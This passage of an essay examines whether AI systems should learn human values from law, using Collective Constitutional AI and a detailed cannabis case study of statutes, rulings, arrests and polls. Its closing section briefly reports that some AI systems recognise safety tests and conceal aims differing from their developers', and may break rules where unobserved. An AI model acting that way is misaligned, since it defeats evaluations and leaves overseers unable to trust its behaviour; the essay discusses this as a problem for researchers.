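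Other companies use law more as a filter. Google forbids people to use its AI for illegal activities. Meta's Llama Guard, a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs, sorts harmful content into categories based partly on law, such as violent crime and defamation.

None of these companies treats a country's statutes as the main record of what its people value. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the published rules affect the models' behavior, because the companies don't disclose in detail how they use law in training. Kolt and colleagues propose giving researchers access to the full instructions that deployed models receive, with trade secrets removed if necessary.

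### Asking the public directly

Developers could ask people how an AI system should behave instead of inferring it from their laws. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023, and Huang and colleagues described the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region. On Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own, the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported. They removed duplicates, rewrote the remaining statements as instructions for an AI system, and trained a model on them. For comparison, they trained a second model on the constitution Anthropic's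 staff had written.

The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's version put more weight on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics, including age, religion and disability.

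These people had no briefing or discussion, unlike the participants in Fishkin's deliberative polls, so the result is closer to an unusually open survey than to considered opinion. Anthropic's staff also had to decide which statements were duplicates and how to turn the statements into instructions. Nay's objection to crowd judgements also applies here, since nobody had authorised these 1,000 people to decide for everyone else.

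But they were at least answering the right question. American legislators have never voted on whether a chatbot should present both sides of an argument, so reading statutes would not have shown that people care about it.

The method works less well when people disagree. One statement would have required the AI to put the common good above individual rights, and another to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support from both groups, so the researchers left both out. The model still has to respond when a user asks whether the state should make vaccination compulsory. A legislature can't always leave such questions undecided, because schools need a rule on whether to admit unvaccinated children.

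## What an AI would get wrong by reading values from law

Cannabis is a better test case than chatbots for what an AI system could learn from law, because American legislators and voters have dealt with it for decades. Suppose a user asks in late 2026 what Americans think of cannabis use. A real system would have read statutes, arrest figures and polls, but considering each separately shows how much the answer depends on the source.

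### Four answers about cannabis

In 1970, Congress put marijuana in Schedule I of the Controlled Substances Act, the class for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. A first possession offence can bring up to a year in prison. An AI system that had only this statute to go on would conclude that Americans strongly disapprove of cannabis, even as a medicine.

Officials can move a drug to a less restrictive schedule without a vote in Congress, so the system would need the regulations too. In April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) moved cannabis products to Schedule III if the federal drug regulator had approved them or a state medical licence covered them. State-licensed recreational cannabis stayed in Schedule I, with its criminal penalties (National Law Review, *Marijuana*, 2026). A hearing on moving the rest began in June and had stalled by October (Mondaq,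 *Cannabis And The Midterm Elections*, 2026), but the Drug Enforcement Administration had filed its final brief by 9 November (Angell, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*, 2026). With the regulations, the system would answer that Americans accept cannabis as a medicine but not for pleasure.

State law could lead the system to a different conclusion. Pew Research Center's *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (2026) lists 24 states that allow recreational use and another 24 that allow only some medical use. Idaho and Kansas allow neither. About 53% of Americans live where recreational use is legal, so the system might now estimate that roughly half the country accepts recreational use.

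Arrest records suggest that even the bans are mild in practice. Police made 201,273 arrests for possession in 2025, according to NPR's *2025 policing trend* (2026). A 2024 federal survey found that about 23% of adults, or some 60 million people, had used cannabis in the previous year, so there was roughly one arrest for every 300 users. All cannabis arrests fell from 870,000 in 2007 to 211,104 in 2025, according to an advocacy group's count reported in Law360's *Legalizing Pot Leads To Fewer Arrests, Report Says* (2026). An AI might conclude that few Americans now want to punish users, except in certain states. Texas police made 29,690 cannabis arrests in 2025, while New York's made 719 for possession and Vermont's 16, according to High Times' *Land of the Free?*.

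But Texans disagree with one another. In November 2026, nearly 72% of Houston's voters voted to make possession of small amounts of marijuana their police's lowest priority, according to early returns reported in High Times' *The Midterms Were Very Good for Legal Weed. Here’s Everything That Changed*, but Texas law stayed the same.

Finally, the system looks at polls. In January 2026, 55% of Americans told Pew that cannabis should be legal for medical and recreational use, 33% for medical use only, and 11% not at all. That summer, Gallup asked how cannabis affects most people who use it, which is closer to the user's question. High Times' *Gallup Cannabis Crosstabs 2026* (2026) reports that 47% said the effect was positive and 46% negative. Only 33% told Gallup in 2025 that cannabis should be illegal, so probably at least one in ten Americans thinks it is bad for most users but still wants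 it to be legal.

| What the system reads | What it would answer |
|---|---|
| The federal statute | Americans strongly disapprove of cannabis |
| The statute and the 2026 order | They accept it as a medicine only |
| State law | Nearly all accept medical use, and about half accept recreational use |
| Arrest records | Few want to punish users, except in states such as Texas |
| Polls | Most want it legal, but they are evenly divided on whether it does users good or harm |

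Only the last answer has much to do with cannabis use itself. Legislators decide whether to allow something, and people often want to allow what they wouldn't recommend.

### What legislators leave out

A man who tells his wife he was working late when he was in a bar has broken no law. American law punishes only some kinds of lies, such as fraud, perjury and false advertising. An AI system that took its values only from law might conclude that Americans don't mind lying unless money or a court is involved.

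A society may also lack a law because of a competing value. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. The justices didn't approve of such lies, but most thought the law gave the government too much power over speech. An AI that found no ban in the statutes couldn't tell whether people thought the conduct was harmless or didn't trust the government to police it.

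Supporters of learning from law could reply that a system can generalise from the lies that law does punish, most of which harm somebody who relied on them. That explains why hiding damp from a tenant is worse than praising an ugly jumper, but not why the wife in the example would feel betrayed even if the lie caused her no loss.

Legislators, like courts, mostly deal with disputes. No statute tells parents to comfort a crying child, because hardly anyone disputes that they should. An AI whose only information about families came from legal texts would have a lot on divorce, neglect and contested wills, and might treat these as most of family life.

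Law does contain traces of values that nobody disputes. If a careless driver kills a parent, for example, courts in many states award the children money for the loss of the parent's care and guidance. But to understand the award, a reader must already know what a parent's care is like. AI systems can learn that from the novels, letters and conversations in their training data, but then law is just one of many sources they use to learn values. Law, unlike a novel, has gone through a public procedure, which matters more for its authority than for how accurately it reflects values.

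### Old laws, state borders and police discretion

The answer from state law came surprisingly close to the polls, since 53% of Americans live where recreational cannabis is legal and 55% want it legal. The match is largely luck. In 2013, Gallup found that 58% of Americans wanted cannabis to be legal, but only Colorado and Washington, with about 4% of the population, had legalised it.

The federal cannabis ban matched public opinion when Congress passed it, since 84% of Americans had opposed legalisation in 1969. It has conflicted with majority opinion for more than a decade. Kolt and colleagues point out that when legislators amend or repeal a statute, the standards of an AI system designed to follow the law update "automatically". But that helps only after the law has changed, and most people changed their minds about cannabis without waiting for the law to change.

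A careful AI system could allow for the delay between a change in public opinion and a change in law. The federal ban on cannabis is more than fifty years old and 24 states have legalised recreational use since 2012, so the system could guess that the federal statute is out of date. Such guesses are most useful on the many questions that pollsters never ask, but they can't help where no state has changed its law yet.

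It can also be unclear which place's law applies. Suppose a man in Idaho asks an AI system to plan a weekend in Washington State, including a visit to a cannabis shop. The company that runs the system is in California and its servers are in Virginia. Kolt and colleagues list the places whose law might apply, including those of the user, the developer, the servers and anyone the action affects. They add that nobody has settled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law to use.

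How the system should act is an ordinary legal problem, and lawyers have rules for deciding which state's law governs a transaction. The system could use the man's location and an up-to-date legal database to tell him that he may buy cannabis in Washington but mustn't bring it home. The border is a much worse guide to values. A state line between neighbouring towns doesn't give their residents opposite moral views. In the states that Pew classes as prohibiting cannabis, 40% of adults think the law is too strict and 10% think it isn't strict enough.

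Legislators also write laws expecting that police won't enforce them every time. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that obeys every speed limit, even when its passenger needs a hospital. Most people would want the car to speed. Courts sometimes excuse such offences afterwards, and people sometimes break unjust laws openly to change them, but neither could happen with a system that never broke a rule.

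Perfect enforcement would change cannabis law even more. If household AI systems reported every user in the states that still ban it, police would have millions of offenders to pursue, and legislators who had tolerated the ban might repeal it within a month. But a system can follow the law without reporting other people. The landlord's agent can refuse to buy cannabis for a tenant in Texas without telling the police about the smell in the hallway.

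A developer could instead treat enforcement as part of the law and train the system on what police and prosecutors actually do, but they don't treat everyone alike. According to NPR, black people accounted for 45% of cannabis possession arrests in 2025, though they are about 14% of the population. A system that learned from arrests which offences matter could also learn to suspect black people more than others.

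### Unjust laws and the need for another standard

An AI system that learned its values from American federal law in 1850 would have learned that people who escaped slavery should be returned to their owners. It could not have learned from the Fugitive Slave Act of that year that this was wrong. Kolt and colleagues' exception for laws that support slavery or genocide therefore requires a standard from outside those laws.

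They suggest that international human rights could provide the standard, which would keep it within law of some kind. But international law covers more than human rights. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a United Nations treaty, countries must limit cannabis to medical and scientific purposes, as National Law Review notes. A system that put treaties above national law would follow that ban over the laws of the 24 US states that legalised recreational use. The developer presumably wants the treaties against slavery and torture, but not the drug treaty, to override national law, and that choice rests on a moral judgement about what the treaties protect.

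One cautious approach is to let the system refuse to take part in an injustice but do nothing more. On the island that bars members of a sect from teaching, an AI agent could decline to remove their names from a shortlist and tell the head teacher why. People would still decide what happens next. This works when an unjust law requires someone to act, but not when it forbids help. The 1850 Act punished anyone who sheltered a fugitive, so a system that could only refuse to act would have complied with it.

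The outside standard could also be public opinion, as measured by polls or by asking people to write rules for the system. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that adding up people's views can't replace moral commitments and only makes them less visible. Somebody still has to decide whose views count, how to ask for them and how to combine them. So a developer's choice of poll matters. In Pew's cannabis poll, which included a medical-use-only option, 55% wanted full legalisation, while 64% chose "legal" in Gallup's, which offered only "legal" or "illegal".

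A total score also doesn't determine what a system may do until the designer chooses a rule for which scores are acceptable. Baum and Slavkovik imagine an AI moderator deciding whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph that shows a naked child. Suppose it gives removal three points for protecting children and gives leaving the picture up four points for preserving history. The moderator may do either if any option with a positive score is acceptable, but it must leave the picture up if only the best option is acceptable.

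This is a good argument against the view that counting opinions makes AI neutral. It applies equally to law, since constitutions and voting rules already contain such choices. Those choices are at least public, and people can campaign to change them.

### Statutes or rulings

If judges and lawyers shield law from public moral opinion, court rulings partly record what professionals think. A developer who wants an AI system to learn popular values has to decide how much weight to give rulings compared with statutes.

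American courts have ruled on cannabis in several ways:

- In 1975, Alaska's supreme court held that the state constitution's right to privacy protects adults who use cannabis at home.
- In 2005, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress may ban home-grown medical cannabis even in California, where voters had approved medical use in 1996.
- In 2021, South Dakota's supreme court struck down a legalisation amendment that 54% of voters had approved the year before, because it covered more than one subject.

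None of these rulings was mainly about whether cannabis use is wrong. The second was mainly about the powers of Congress and the third about how to draft a ballot measure, so a system that treated them as evidence of disapproval would be misreading them.

People who want the public to have the last word would want an AI to give more weight to statutes, and more still to referendums. They would also want it to look beyond the legal code, which doesn't record failed proposals. In November 2026, Massachusetts voters refused by 74.4% to 25.6% to end legal cannabis sales (Seyfarth Shaw, *The Week In Weed*, 2026). That vote is much better evidence of what they want than the statute they left unchanged. On the same day, 68% of Idaho's voters rejected an amendment under which only legislators could have legalised cannabis. They refused to let legislators insulate the law from them, but the vote didn't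 show whether they supported legalisation.

An AI that records only whether a ballot measure passed can also mistake what most voters wanted. In Florida in 2024, more than half of voters supported recreational cannabis, but it stayed illegal because the amendment needed 60%, according to KFF Health News' *Florida, North And South Dakota Reject Pot Legalization* (2024).

Those who follow Dworkin would give rulings more weight and would want the system to learn the principles behind them, even where most people apply those principles badly. Those who agree with Scalia would have it learn present values from recent statutes instead, because they think judges should base constitutional rulings on what people adopted long ago. Robinson and Darley's work suggests a third source, ordinary people's judgements of particular offenders.

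A developer could also weight rulings by how much electoral pressure the judges face. If the prospect of an election makes justices more willing to uphold death sentences, that pressure makes their rulings worse evidence of what the law required but may make them better evidence of public opinion.

But no system could ignore rulings altogether, because statutes are hard to understand without them. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) illustrates this with Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, or an ambulance on its way to a heart attack, becomes clear only as people decide particular cases. Caputo also cites Cass Sunstein's idea that people often agree on the result of a case while disagreeing about the reasons. Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements" and thinks they help people with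 different values live together.

They also limit what a system can learn from a result, as with the imagined bill on assisted dying, whose supporters backed it for different reasons. In a 2024 Pew survey, 52% of Americans said legal recreational cannabis was good for local economies, 42% said it made criminal justice fairer, and 21% said it made communities safer. Someone in Massachusetts who voted to keep sales legal because of the tax revenue might change sides if the revenue fell.

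Caputo proposes asking people about cases as well as principles. Someone who supports "respect personal freedom" would see examples written by an AI system and mark which ones fit what they meant. For cannabis, the examples might include a nurse who smokes on her day off and a father who smokes in the car with his son. Researchers could then look for people who chose different principles but agreed about the nurse. Caputo admits that the AI system may write mostly typical examples, though it would learn more from unusual ones.

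A sensible developer would probably use rulings to work out what a statute requires, and treat them as evidence of public values only when the judges were clearly relying on those values. The AI would still have to decide many things for itself. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, because both extend patterns from past decisions to new cases and need something else to guide them when several answers fit. If the comparison holds, the dispute over shielding judges from public opinion also applies to AI. A company that trains its AI to ignore public anger has made a choice much like giving a judge life tenure, except that the AI has not gone through appointment hearings.

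### Updating when the law changes

On 23 April 2026, federal law stopped treating state-licensed medical cannabis as a drug with no accepted medical use. An AI system that helps a clinic keep its records should have followed the new rules as soon as they applied. But it had no reason to think that Americans' values had changed overnight, since 88% had already said in a January Pew survey that medical use should be legal.

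So developers should update the system's conduct when the law changes, but update its estimate of people's values only as far as the new law is evidence about them. An order from an acting attorney general is weaker evidence than a referendum. Keeping the two updates separate is also practical, because a developer can quickly correct a legal database that the system consults, while changing what it learned in training is likely to take much more work.

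Waldron's side would insist that an AI system obey a new law immediately, because waiting to see whether the law lasted would give the system a veto. Hamilton and Devlin wanted delay, but from judges or legislators, and neither gives a software company a reason to add its own. They would be more cautious about inferring values from a new law, and might tell the system to wait some years before treating a law that followed a shocking crime as evidence of a settled conviction. Under Raz's idea of the rule of law, the system also shouldn't apply a new rule to what people did before it existed.

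Immediate compliance is dangerous if the new rule isn't really law. Suppose a president issues a decree cancelling an election and tells government AI agents to enforce it. Kolt and colleagues hope that law-abiding systems would make it harder to seize power this way. To do that, the systems would have to check whether the constitution allows the decree, and they would need a procedure to follow while the courts decide. A short delay before they carry out drastic and irreversible orders would be worth having, even for people who distrust judges.

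### AI systems that help write the law

In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. A councillor then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. An AI system that later studies Porto Alegre's laws to learn what its people value will be reading laws that include an ordinance another AI system wrote.

Kolt and colleagues warn that this could become circular, with AI systems in effect writing the rules that govern them. Suppose legislators in 20 states each ask the same system to draft a cannabis law. Each time, it suggests a limit of one ounce because that figure is common in existing statutes, and nobody objects. Its successor then finds 20 new statutes with the same limit and treats them as strong evidence of a consensus. If the legislators never thought about the figure, the 20 statutes provide about as much evidence as one.

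Human lawmakers also copy. Many states borrowed from the Model Penal Code, and lobbyists give legislators finished bills. But a few AI systems could draft laws almost everywhere and then train on those laws, which could reinforce the systems' errors. Kolt and colleagues compare this to an industry gaining control of its regulator.

They suggest limiting AI's part in lawmaking and keeping important decisions with people. Nay also wants people alone to make new law, for the same reason. But it's hard to say where drafting ends and deciding begins. A legislator who votes for a bill after reading an AI's summary of it has formally made the decision. Legislatures could at least record which passages an AI system wrote, and developers could give those passages less weight as evidence of values. Developers shouldn't ignore the passages completely, since legislators may have debated one for weeks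 and adopted it because they agreed with it.

### Knowing values and caring about them

All these problems concern what an AI system would learn, but an early objection to Nay's proposal was that learning is the easier part. A highly capable system will understand what people want whether or not anyone teaches it law, and the danger is that it won't care. A swindler, for example, understands people's values well and uses that knowledge to rob them.

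Nay replied that some arguments about the danger of AI do rest on the difficulty of telling a system what people want, and that law can help with this. He accepted that getting a system to care about a goal it understands may be the hardest part of alignment. The reply is fair, but it matters less now that AI systems are better at reading law, because little of the remaining danger comes from systems that lack basic legal concepts such as fraud.

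Kolt and colleagues draw on Hart's distinction between two ways of obeying the law. A driver who stops at a red light only when there is a camera treats the law as a source of penalties. Another stops even on an empty road because she accepts the rule as a standard for her own driving. Hart called this second attitude the internal point of view. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers might give AI systems something like it, so that the systems respect a law's purpose and don't look for loopholes.

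An observer can't tell the two drivers apart where there is a camera. Researchers who test AI systems face a harder version of this problem because some systems can recognise a safety test and some have concealed that their aims differ from their developers', as Kolt and colleagues note. A company that trains its system to score well on tests of legal compliance may get one that accepts the law or one that has learned to break it where nobody is checking. Teaching the second kind more law would help it find places where nobody is checking.
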